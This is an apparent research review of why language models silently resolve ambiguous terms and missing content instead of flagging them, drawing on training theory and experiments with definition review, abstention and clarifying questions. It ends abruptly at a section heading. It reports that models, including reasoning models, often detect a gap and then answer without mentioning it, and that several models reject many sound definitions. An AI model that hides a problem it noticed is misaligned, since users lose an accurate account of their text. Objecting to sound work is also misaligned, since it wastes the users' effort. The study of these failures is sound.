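# Why language models fill in unclear terms and missing content instead of flagging them

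## What it means to fill a gap instead of flagging it

When people ask a large language model to answer questions, edit drafts or review documents, the text they provide often contains a word with two meanings or leaves out something a reader needs. Flagging means telling the user about the problem. In silent resolution, the model instead picks one meaning or fills in the missing content without telling the user. Researchers have recorded silent resolution in programming, legal reasoning, data analysis and the checking of technical definitions. One hypothesis is that it results from how the models are trained.

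A short example shows what is at stake. A manager asks a model to check the reasoning in this paragraph:

> The clinic should keep its evening sessions. Attendance rose 20 percent in the months after they began, so the sessions reach people the clinic was missing.

The argument depends on the meaning of "attendance", which can be the number of visits or the number of different people who came. The figure supports the conclusion if it is the number of people, but if it is the number of visits, the same patients may have come more often.

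A model might write, "The recommendation is well supported, since a fifth more people now use the clinic." This is silent resolution, because the model has taken attendance to mean the number of different people without telling the manager. It could instead write, "I take attendance to mean the number of different people. On that reading the recommendation follows; if the figure counts visits, it does not." This gives the manager both a flag and an answer. The model could also reply with a clarifying question, such as "Does attendance count visits or people?" A critical review can also resolve the term silently. If the model writes, "The argument fails, because regular patients are just coming more often," it has assumed that attendance counts visits, again without telling the manager.

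Researchers disagree about how much a response must contain before it counts as a flag. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) requires the response to quote the words at issue, give at least two readings, and mark every later claim that depends on the choice of reading. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of whether coding assistants ask about unclear instructions, counts "Can you provide more details?" as a failure because it does not say which details are missing. It also fails an assistant that states an assumption and moves on. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026), a set of data-science tasks with deliberately unclear goals, accepts a stated assumption as a flag if the response invites the user to overrule it.

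### Kinds of unclear text

A word or passage is ambiguous when it has two or more readings and the text doesn't make clear which one the writer meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a check in which a model translated each of 64 haemodialysis requirements into formal logic five times. Twelve were sensitive to how the model read them. One pair of requirements set air-detection thresholds for "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200.

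Vagueness is different because a vague word has one meaning with unclear boundaries. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the examples of a man 180 cm in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and an elevator, which some people count as a vehicle and others do not.

A text is underspecified when it leaves out something the reader needs, even if every word is clear. "I am going to visit one of my sisters" leaves open which sister. "I ordered filet mignon" leaves open whether the meat was cooked or raw, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a customer would complain about getting raw meat in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. The gap is an omission if the document should have contained the missing information.

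An undefined term is usually easy to notice. If a procurement report ranks suppliers by "readiness index" without explaining how it is calculated, a reader can see that something is missing. It is much harder to notice when a familiar word has a local definition, a special meaning that one document or community gives it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only that clause will tend to read the word in its usual, wider sense. Wu and Xiao are right that the clause gives no sign of the narrow meaning, though an experienced reader of contracts would know from the capital letter that a definition exists somewhere. Local meanings can be even harder to spot in technical abbreviations.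 In an example from *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), the label DISCH marks the discharge side of a mixing box on one air handler and a point after the coil on another.

Authors draw these boundaries differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well, and many experiments on "ambiguous" questions use questions that only lack a date or a place. Two studies that report a rate for ambiguity may therefore have measured different things.

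### The hypothesis

The hypothesis makes two testable claims, one about behaviour and one about its cause. The first is that a model, given a text with a defect that changes what follows from it, will usually respond as though the text were sound and will not mention the defect unless the user asks it to look. This claim would be refuted if models often flagged defective texts unprompted but rarely flagged matched sound ones. The second is that pre-training and instruction tuning produce this tendency. If so, changing the training data or the rewards while keeping everything else fixed should change how often the model flags defects.

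The hypothesis did not come from a single paper, and several groups described its behavioural part in 2026 under different names. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one meaning for a contested term such as "hate speech". *ClarEval* uses "silent failure" for cases such as a coding assistant taking "clean up" to mean deleting the rows with missing values. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) uses "interpretive closure" in its study of questions about other people's ambiguous behaviour.

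*Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that the most common error across models in legal reasoning was to treat a statement as following from a text when the text left it open. Formal logic solvers, which cannot use unstated assumptions, made the opposite error. The human annotators also disagreed mostly about whether a statement followed from the text or was left open, so some of the difficulty comes from the material rather than the models.

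The clearest case comes from *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026), which removed phrases from standard definitions and asked models whether the results were correct. One definition described standby redundancy as the use of spare elements "left inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element". Without the last four words, the definition leaves out what has to fail. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode on, accepted the shortened version and restored the missing phrase in its explanation, which referred to a failure of the primary element.

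Most of this work documents what models do more than it explains why they do it. An explanation has to start with the two stages of training.

Pre-training comes first. The model receives text from a very large collection and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

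P(x₁, …, xₜ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives the example "the cat sat on the", which could reasonably continue with "mat", "floor" or "couch". A well-trained model spreads its probability over all of them, but the sentence it generates can contain only one. The paper calls this "ambiguity", although the phrase itself is clear and only its continuation is open. Training specifically rewards a remark that a text is unclear only where the people who wrote the training text made such remarks themselves.

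Instruction tuning then teaches the model to follow requests. Developers show it requests paired with good responses, then often have it write its own responses and reward the better ones. At first only people could supply reliable ratings, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*; cheaper feedback from other models came later. The model learns to produce more of whatever earns high ratings, so if raters prefer a direct answer over a question about what they meant, tuning will favour direct answers. The training stages are not cleanly separated, which makes it harder to attribute gap-filling to one of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has for example trained models on generated documents that resemble pre-training text, and found that the resulting change in behaviour survived later reinforcement learning.

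### Three explanations of a missing flag

A model that does not flag a defect may have missed it, noticed it and said nothing, or noticed it and judged it harmless. "Noticed" is a loose term for a machine, but researchers can check whether information about the defect appears outside the ordinary answer: in the reasoning that many models write out first, in the numerical activity inside the network, or in the reply to a direct question.

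| Explanation | Signs of the defect outside the ordinary answer | Effect of raising the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | None | No more flags |
| Noticed and said nothing | Present, with no reason for passing over it | No more flags |
| Judged it harmless | Present, with a reason for passing over it | More flags where the choice of reading changes the result |

Stoisser and colleagues looked for such signs in written reasoning. In one group of their tasks, the agent had to build a model that predicts "value" from a table with two equally plausible columns, val_1 and val_2. An LLM judge, a language model that scores text, then read the agents' reasoning and final summaries. Gemini 3 Flash named the problem outright in its reasoning in 64% of runs, and GPT-5.4 Nano in none. In another group of tasks, the instructions left out how the results would be scored, and no agent named the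 gap outright in its reasoning. In both groups, no agent's summaries invited the user to overrule its choice in more than 4% of runs. The agents had nobody to ask in this condition, but they could have added a sentence to the summary. The summaries therefore usually didn't show whether an agent had missed the problem or had noticed it without mentioning it. The choice of column also had a large effect on the score. Runs on the intended column averaged between 0.70 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and runs on the other column between 0.13 and 0.17.

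A second kind of evidence comes from models' internal activity. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside a network as input, to separate clear questions from questions lacking context such as a time or a place. It was right 91 to 97% of the time on three small models. A probe can succeed by detecting an incidental difference, such as clear questions containing more dates, and its success does not prove that the model uses the information. But the paper also reports that altering the relevant activity directly shifted models from answering towards abstaining, which is stronger evidence that they use it.

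Asking a model directly whether a sentence is ambiguous is easier, but the answers are harder to interpret. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), probes identified ambiguity more accurately than the models' own answers did, and one model called almost every sentence ambiguous. Comparing a model's answers to direct questions with its ordinary responses can still be informative. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise ambiguity when asked to judge it but rarely mention it when answering.

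The best candidate so far for "judged it harmless" is Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiment on definitions. Ejaz and colleagues examined 50 falsified definitions that it had accepted, and in 62% of them its explanation engaged with the flaw and excused it. Some of their cases could be explained another way. One definition of demand paging no longer said where the pages go, and Opus 4.6 accepted it and wrote that they go "into main memory". Ejaz and colleagues think the model noticed the problem and dismissed it, but a model that had read the missing words into the text without noticing they were missing would have written the same thing. A better test would vary the consequences of the gap and check whether the model flags more serious gaps more often.

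### Detection rate and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of real defects that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of passages without such a defect that the reviewer flags. Both rates are needed because a reviewer can detect every defect by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Both kinds of reviewer appear in the experiments. For the data-science tasks in this table, a question to the user counts as a flag.

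| Model and task | Flags on defective text | Flags on sound text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning, judging definitions | 96.2% | 83.7% | 12.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judging definitions | 63.0% | 25.4% | 37.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, unclear column, told it may ask | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, unclear column, told to ask only if necessary | 67% | 2% | 65 points |
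| GPT-5.4, missing scoring rule, told to ask only if necessary | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

GPT-5.2 detects far more defects than Opus 4.6, but it also flags far more sound definitions. If 5 definitions in a glossary of 100 were defective, GPT-5.2 would flag about 84 definitions at these rates, 5 of them correctly, while Opus 4.6 would flag about 27, 3 of them correctly. Both lists would frustrate an editor, but the second is much closer to usable. The two Haiku rows differ only in the instructions about asking, so a published rate describes a model together with a prompt. The high false-alarm rates also count against any simple version of the hypothesis, because some models object to sound text most of the time when asked directly whether it is correct.

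### When silence is right

In ordinary conversation, people mostly want ambiguity resolved silently. Many sentences that linguists would call ambiguous leave no doubt about what the speaker meant, and a waiter doesn't need to ask whether a customer wants the filet mignon cooked. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues want models to give a request its most plausible interpretation, reading it "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may be glad of several. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who are critical of silent resolution, grant that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful.

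Needless questions are a problem too. When Stoisser and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 that it could ask one question, 88% of its questions on tasks with a clearly stated target were about style. Filling a gap without flagging it does little harm when context leaves only one plausible reading, or when every reading leads to the same answer. Mistakes are also easy to fix in a conversation, because a user who gets the wrong thing can say so in the next message.

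Most of these excuses don't apply to reviewing. The person who asks for a review wants to know what is wrong with the text, and a good guess at its meaning does not tell them. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) gives its terminology reviewer a list of faults to find, including undefined terms, terms that disagree with their own definitions, and several terms for one concept. A fluent reader can read past all of these without trouble, so someone has to be told to look for them. In the dialysis requirements, a reviewer may guess correctly which threshold the writer intended at 200 mL/min, but unless the review mentions the ambiguity, the requirement stays as it was and the engineer who builds the machine may guess differently.

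## Why training would teach a model to fill gaps

Pre-training gives a model no particular reason to mention that a term is unclear, and instruction tuning can discourage it from doing so. Two small calculations show how. Experiments on models at different stages of training support parts of this account and contradict others.

### Predicting the next word

Take the clinic report again, where "attendance" could count people or visits. Suppose the text so far ends "Attendance rose 20 percent, so the clinic saw a fifth more". The probability of each possible next word is a sum over the senses of the unclear term:

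P(next | text) = Σ P(sense | text) × P(next | sense, text)

The first factor is the weight on a sense, given the text so far. The second is the probability of the next word if that sense is correct. The network need not store the two factors separately, because any consistent set of probabilities satisfies this rule.

Suppose that 70% of writers who use such a sentence mean people, 30% mean visits, and only two next words are possible.

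| Sense of "attendance" | Weight | Chance of "patients" next | Chance of "visits" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Visits | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The probability of "patients" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which leaves 0.31 for "visits". Pre-training scores these predictions by their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. With natural logarithms, a model that weights the two senses correctly averages a loss of 0.62. A model that treats the senses as equally likely averages 0.66, and one that ignores the visits sense averages 0.79. So pre-training teaches a model something about ambiguity, because ignoring the second sense raises the loss. Weighting the senses correctly lowers the loss, but stating that there are two doesn't lower it further.

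If the model generates "patients", the weight on the people sense rises from 0.70 to 0.63 / 0.69, or about 0.91, and the model generates the next sentence using that higher weight. A few sentences later, the text reads as if the term had always had only one meaning, although no step was a decision to hide the other.

Flagging an unclear term is one possible continuation of a text, and training scores it like any other. Suppose a fraction r of training texts flag the term at a given point, and the model assigns probability m to doing so. The average loss on that choice is −r ln m − (1 − r) ln(1 − m), which is lowest when m equals r. If one text in 200 flags the term, a model that matches this rate has a loss of 0.03, and a model that flags it a fifth of the time has a loss of 0.23. A well-fitted model therefore flags unclear terms as often as its training texts do in similar circumstances.

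That rate is probably low. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues counted requests for clarification in three collections of conversations between people. Teachers of English asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, people giving emotional support in 3.1%, and people asking for donations in 0.3%. All of them could expect a reply within moments. Someone writing a report usually knows what they meant and has nobody to ask, so queries about terms are presumably even rarer in ordinary documents.

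The sum also covers only the senses that the model has some grounds to consider. If a contract defines "Trademarks" in an exhibit that the model has not seen, nearly all the weight goes to the usual meaning and there is little uncertainty to report. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a related result about missing facts. They imagine using a model to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors, by checking whether it gives each statement more than a threshold probability. Its rate of generating errors then has a lower limit:

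error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies, which they argue is small after pre-training. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, and each has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model therefore cannot tell which date is correct for a birthday it has not learned, and it will produce wrong dates even if its training text contained no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts errors on at least a fifth of birthdays.

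A private definition in a contract is arbitrary in much the same way. But the theorem counts false statements, so a model that guesses the definition correctly without disclosing the guess makes no error by that measure. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know". Pre-training does not produce such a model because it would predict text very poorly.

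### Imitating a careful referee

One objection is that asking a model for a review should be enough to get flags. The training texts include referee reports, code reviews and editors' queries, and a model's predictions depend on all the text that comes before them. The rate r might therefore be one in 200 in the middle of a clinic report and one in two in a strict referee's letter about that report.

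The objection is partly right. Models often object when asked directly whether a definition is correct, but some, like GPT-5.2, object to sound definitions almost as often as to defective ones. One conjecture is that models read many referees' complaints without the passages that provoked them, because those faults are usually fixed before publication. A model may then learn how referees write more easily than what they react to, and so object to sound definitions too.

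Asking the model to act as a strict referee also can't supply what it lacks. If the model gives almost no weight to a term's local meaning, the role won't raise that weight much, and an omission leaves no words for the network to attend to. Most users ask for a summary or an answer rather than a strict review, and the most likely continuation of such a request is the summary or answer itself.

Shaikh and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave GPT-3.5 each conversation up to the point where the teacher, supporter or fundraiser was about to write, and told it to play that person. It asked for clarification in 0.6% of its messages as the teacher and in none as the supporter or fundraiser. A faithful imitation would have come much closer to the human rates. Either telling the model to play an expert does not make it adopt the expert's habits, or later training has overridden them.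 The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because GPT-3.5 had already had that later training.

They then told the model to clarify when necessary and to ask follow-up questions. In the emotional-support conversations, clarification rose from zero to 1.2% of messages, and follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for humans. The model and the human supporters still agreed on when to ask for clarification slightly less often than expected by chance.

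### Rewarding the guess

Instruction tuning favors replies that raters score highly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a model guessing at the user's meaning is right with probability p, so its expected score is p. Suppose also that raters who see only the first reply give a clarifying question 0.4, because it is polite and sensible but does not contain what the user wanted. Guessing then has a higher expected score than asking whenever p is above 0.4. With two equally likely readings, p is 0.5, so the model would score higher on average by guessing.

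Raters who see the whole exchange would score the clarifying question differently. If the user's reply lets the model answer correctly 95% of the time, and the time lost to the extra turn lowers the score by 0.1, asking scores 0.85 on average.

| What the score depends on | Score for a guess | Score for asking | Guessing wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam marking, with nothing for "I don't know" | p | 0 | p is above 0 |
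| The first reply only | p | 0.40 | p is above 0.40 |
| The whole exchange | p | 0.85 | p is above 0.85 |

For the clinic report, where p is 0.7, a model should guess under the first two schemes and ask under the third. The last scheme also discourages needless questions, since a guess that is right 95% of the time still scores higher than asking.

The first row describes most published tests of language models, according to Kalai and colleagues. They imagine two otherwise similar models, one that always signals when it is unsure and one that guesses instead. The guesser will rank higher on any test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A developer who chooses between versions by their test scores will therefore favour the guesser, whatever the human raters think.

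The middle row may overstate how well raters judge guesses. The person scoring a reply often didn't make the request, and may not have noticed the second reading. A rater who takes "attendance" to mean people will mark a guess based on that reading as correct. In practice, p is then the chance that the guess matches the reading the rater assumed, which will be high for the ambiguities that readers tend to overlook.

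Reward also changes how the model treats the less likely interpretation. In pre-training, the model minimizes its loss by keeping a weight of 0.7 on people and 0.3 on visits. If it chose between them in proportion to those weights when answering, it would be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always chose people, it would be right 70% of the time, so training on rewards pushes it towards choosing people every time.

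*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a narrowing of this kind. It compares Qwen3-14B before and after tuning, using ten answers to each of 200 questions. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.3 distinct groups on average and the tuned model's into 3.6. The share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 1% to 28.5%. The questions test common misconceptions rather than ambiguous terms. The groups also depend on shared word pairs, so some of the change is probably more uniform wording. If the same narrowing happens with ambiguous terms, a user who asks a tuned model the same question twice is less likely to get a different reading that would show the term was unclear.

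### Scoring a reply by the turns that follow

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini assumed one meaning of "football", for example, instead of asking because raters see only a single reply. They tested an alternative way of rating replies, based on how the conversation turns out.

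Their method uses factual questions that different people had answered differently. A simulated user stands for each answer. When the model asks a clarifying question, each simulated user replies according to the answer they have in mind, and the model then answers each of them. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer's score is the share of users who expected that answer. If an ambiguous question has two users, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores at most 0.5, while a good clarifying question can score 1. If the scores tie, the method prefers the direct answer, so that the model does not learn to ask questions that don't help.

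They trained three small models on these scores and compared them with versions trained on scores from an existing reward model, which had learned from 3.8 million ratings of single replies. The figures below are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well a system's answers match the set that the users expected.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
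| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, later-turn ratings | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, later-turn ratings | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Later-turn ratings beat single-reply ratings by four to six points on every model. Both versions in that comparison always ask a clarifying question, so the result concerns which question is more useful. It suggests that raters who see one reply judge clarifying questions poorly, but it does not show that their ratings stop models from asking them.

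The systems in the last row could choose whether to ask, and the later-turn ratings made them ask more often. The share of questions on which they asked rose from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues did not train a system with that choice on single-reply ratings, which is the comparison most needed to test the theory.

The extra questions were also poorly targeted by human standards. Llama 2's decisions to ask or answer agreed with people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be correct, with 62% accuracy against 55% for random choice. Training arguably taught it this, because the reward depends on whether asking improves the outcome, not on whether the wording is ambiguous.

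### Base models and tuned models

The most direct test of the hypothesis would compare a base model, which has had only pre-training, with its tuned successor. A researcher would give both models the same documents, some with an unclear term and some without, and count the flags each one raises. No one appears to have run this experiment. It would be awkward to run because a base model continues text instead of taking requests. The researcher would first have to show it a few worked examples, and the number of flags in those examples would influence how many the model raises.

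The closest available evidence goes against the simple explanation that training teaches models to fill gaps. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One gives a dose of medicine for a dog in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but leaves out her weight. An LLM judge counted a response as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of their models after each stage of tuning, so comparing the copies shows how each stage changed the share of these questions on which the model abstained.

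| Stage | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After training on example responses | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After training on preferences | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Overall, tuning made these models hold back from answering more often, and the largest or joint-largest gain came from preference training, the stage that should encourage gap-filling if the reward argument is right. But the average covers very different questions, including ones about the future and ones with false premises. On questions whose context lacks a key detail, tuning made the 8B model worse at holding back, with a sharp drop during training on example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few such questions. This exception matters here because a document with something missing is much more like a question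 with missing context than a question about who will host the 2050 Olympics.

Part of the problem may exist before any tuning. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested how well Qwen2.5-7B could list all the acceptable answers to 240 problems, which had about five answers each on average. With identical prompts, the base and tuned versions did equally well, and the base model scored only 0.38 out of 1. It offered plenty of candidates, but many were wrong. A model that cannot list the possibilities would probably have trouble warning a user about them. However, listing words is a different task from reviewing a text, and the result covers only one model at one size.

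Shaikh and colleagues found that in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of paired responses, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, against 18.4% of the rejected ones. The reward argument predicts this pattern, although the count includes every kind of question and the preferences are synthetic. They then trained Mistral 7B on example conversations and afterward on these preferences, saving ten copies of the model during each stage. Training on the conversations had no measurable effect on how closely the model matched people in when it asked for clarification, followed up or acknowledged a message. Training on the preferences steadily reduced that match for all three.

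The result is weaker for clarification. The finished model asked for clarification in 0.9% of its messages, compared with 0.5% before preference training, and both margins of error are nearly as large as the figures themselves. The training seems to have made the questions less well placed, but not rarer. Su and Cardie propose that reward training teaches models to hide ambiguity they can recognise, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after tuning.

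### Training models to reason

The evidence is stronger for a later kind of tuning, in which developers train models to write out long chains of reasoning and often reward them for correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the tuned models they were built from. Abstention fell from 0.66 to 0.46 in one pair and from 0.71 to 0.43 in the other, while accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where reasoning models perform best. In one question, about how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, the ladder's length and the speed of its foot had been removed, but the reasoning model s1.1 tried to solve it anyway. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or fell. OpenAI's o1 abstained about as often as ordinary models, so such a large drop is not inevitable.

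Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, extended the comparison to six model families. They warned every model that information might be missing and told it to abstain if so. The ordinary tuned models did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models did better at answering. Part of that reversal could be because reasoning models are better at answering. Their reasoning is more revealing, because they had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of it and then carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that such models detect that a problem cannot be solved but do not report it in their answers.

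Newer models also seem to need less conversation. In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave models vague analysis tasks and a simulated user who would answer questions. Successive generations generally solved more tasks in fewer exchanges. This is consistent with training that rewarded finished answers, but the generations also differ in many other ways.

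The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the training problems. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong answer scored 0. Every problem had an answer, so a refusal also always scored 0, as in the first row of the reward table above. After training, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a separate set of unanswerable problems fell from 30% to 8%.

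They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with versions that lacked a necessary fact or had some other flaw, and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer those. The same model now refused 85% of the unanswerable problems, and its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics was 85% instead of 90%. Two of the other models changed almost as much. The smallest refused only 4% until flawed problems made up nearly a third of its training problems.

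This is close to what the hypothesis requires, because the behaviour changed with the reward while the model and method stayed the same. But the behaviour was a fixed phrase from the prompt, whereas a reviewer has to find the unclear term and explain what is wrong with it. Song and colleagues also found that the retrained model refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although its training had contained only mathematics. They take this as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. However, their answerable test questions were all mathematical, so the model may have been refusing factual questions in general.

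## Experiments in reviewing definitions and terminology

Ejaz and colleagues directly tested how well models review definitions, using ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary of software engineering. They took 4,618 of its definitions and made one damaged copy of each, either by deleting an essential phrase or by swapping a key term for a similar word. They chose the substitutes with GloVe, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Six model configurations then judged whether each original and damaged definition was correct and explained their judgments.

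### Deleted phrases and swapped words

| Configuration | Deletions detected | Swapped words detected | Sound definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 48.4% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 91.6% | 98.3% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 93.9% | 99.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano, without reasoning | 87.2% | 96.0% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 89.6% | 95.5% | 77.8% |
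| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 94.4% | 98.7% | 83.7% |

Every configuration detected swapped words more often than deletions. Ejaz and colleagues attribute this to pre-training. A model trained to predict the next word gives a misplaced word a low probability, which makes a swap easy to detect. A deletion often leaves only plausible words. To detect the gap, the model must compare the definition with what a complete one would contain, and next-word prediction does not directly train that comparison. The explanation is reasonable, but Ejaz and colleagues present it as exploratory and did not compare models at different stages of training. Swaps may also damage a definition more than deletions do.

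The shortened definition of standby redundancy described earlier omits the words "in a primary element", so the failure could be anywhere in the system, including in another spare. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning both accepted the definition. GPT-5.2 had filled in the missing phrase from its own knowledge and then judged the repaired version.

Opus 4.6 also filled the gap in the definition of demand paging, a way of managing a computer's memory. The damaged copy specifies when pages of data leave auxiliary storage but omits that they go "to main storage". Ejaz and colleagues conclude that broad background knowledge can hinder a reviewer, because the reviewer uses it to fill in missing text before the gap causes any difficulty.

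Opus 4.6's verdict on the shortened definition of demand paging is defensible, though. The definition is incomplete, but a reader asked whether it is correct could fairly say yes, because pages do leave auxiliary storage only when the computer needs them. Some of Opus 4.6's "missed" deletions may therefore reflect a disagreement about how complete a definition has to be.

All six configurations accepted the same 69 damaged definitions, 62 of which had text deleted. One definition of "conversational" described a system "in which the interaction resembles a human dialog" but left out the original's "between the user and the system". Ejaz and colleagues acknowledge that people would also find this omission hard to spot.

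They also suspect that reasoning can make a model worse at this task. In 78 cases, both reasoning configurations accepted a damaged definition that at least one of the four configurations without reasoning rejected. This is weak evidence because those four also rejected between 62% and 84% of the sound definitions, so at least one of them would probably have objected to almost any text.

### Rejecting sound definitions

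Five of the six configurations rejected more than 60% of the sound definitions. If models generally preferred to read charitably, they should have rejected fewer.

Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of these wrong rejections from each configuration. In every configuration except GPT-5.2 with reasoning, at least 86% were based on a fault that the definition did not have. The models had misread a term, added a requirement of their own or described a different concept. This fits the conjecture that models learn how referees write more easily than they learn what referees react to.

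By contrast, 62% of the wrong rejections by GPT-5.2 with reasoning made an accurate criticism but applied a stricter standard than the vocabulary does. Some of these may deserve to count as valid, since the experiment treats the ISO wording as correct, and an official definition can still be loose. If the sample is representative, GPT-5.2's plainly mistaken rejections covered about 25% of the sound definitions, the same share that Opus 4.6 rejected in total.

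Despite the high rejection rates, the models usually detected the damage for the right reason. Ejaz and colleagues also read 50 successful detections from each configuration, and the explanations named the real fault in 88 to 100% of them. The rate was 88% even for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which rejected nearly everything. The models may have known some of the original wordings from training, which would help them notice a missing phrase but would not help with a definition that appears in only one contract.

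The percentages make Opus 4.6 look like the most discerning of the six, but part of its advantage is that it objects less readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. It supposes that a reviewer gives every definition a score for how faulty it looks, that the scores of sound and damaged definitions follow two normal curves of equal width, and that the reviewer objects above some threshold. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

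d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For deletions, d′ is about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 and also about 0.6 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. On this measure they are equally good at telling damaged definitions from sound ones, and they differ in where they set the threshold. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reach 1.1. For swapped words, Opus 4.6 reaches 1.6 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning 1.9. The assumption about the curves is untested here, but the calculation does suggest that reasoning helped GPT-5.2, mainly by reducing its false alarms.

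Verdicts from a reviewer with a low threshold can badly misrepresent a document. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct the count when the judge's error rates are known. Suppose a fraction θ of the definitions in a glossary are sound, and a judge accepts sound definitions at rate a and rejects defective ones at rate r. The share it accepts is then

p = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − r), so θ = (p + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

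If 95% of the definitions were sound, GPT-5.2 without reasoning would accept only about 16% of them, and the formula would correctly give 95%. But a + r − 1 is 0.125 for this model, so an error of one percentage point in p would shift the estimate by eight points. Even with an exact count, an editor would not know which definitions to fix.

Over-rejection also occurs in other kinds of judging. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), an LLM judge graded answers to factual questions. It disagreed with human-checked labels on 14 answers, and in 13 of those cases it had rejected a correct answer.

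### What the question may contribute

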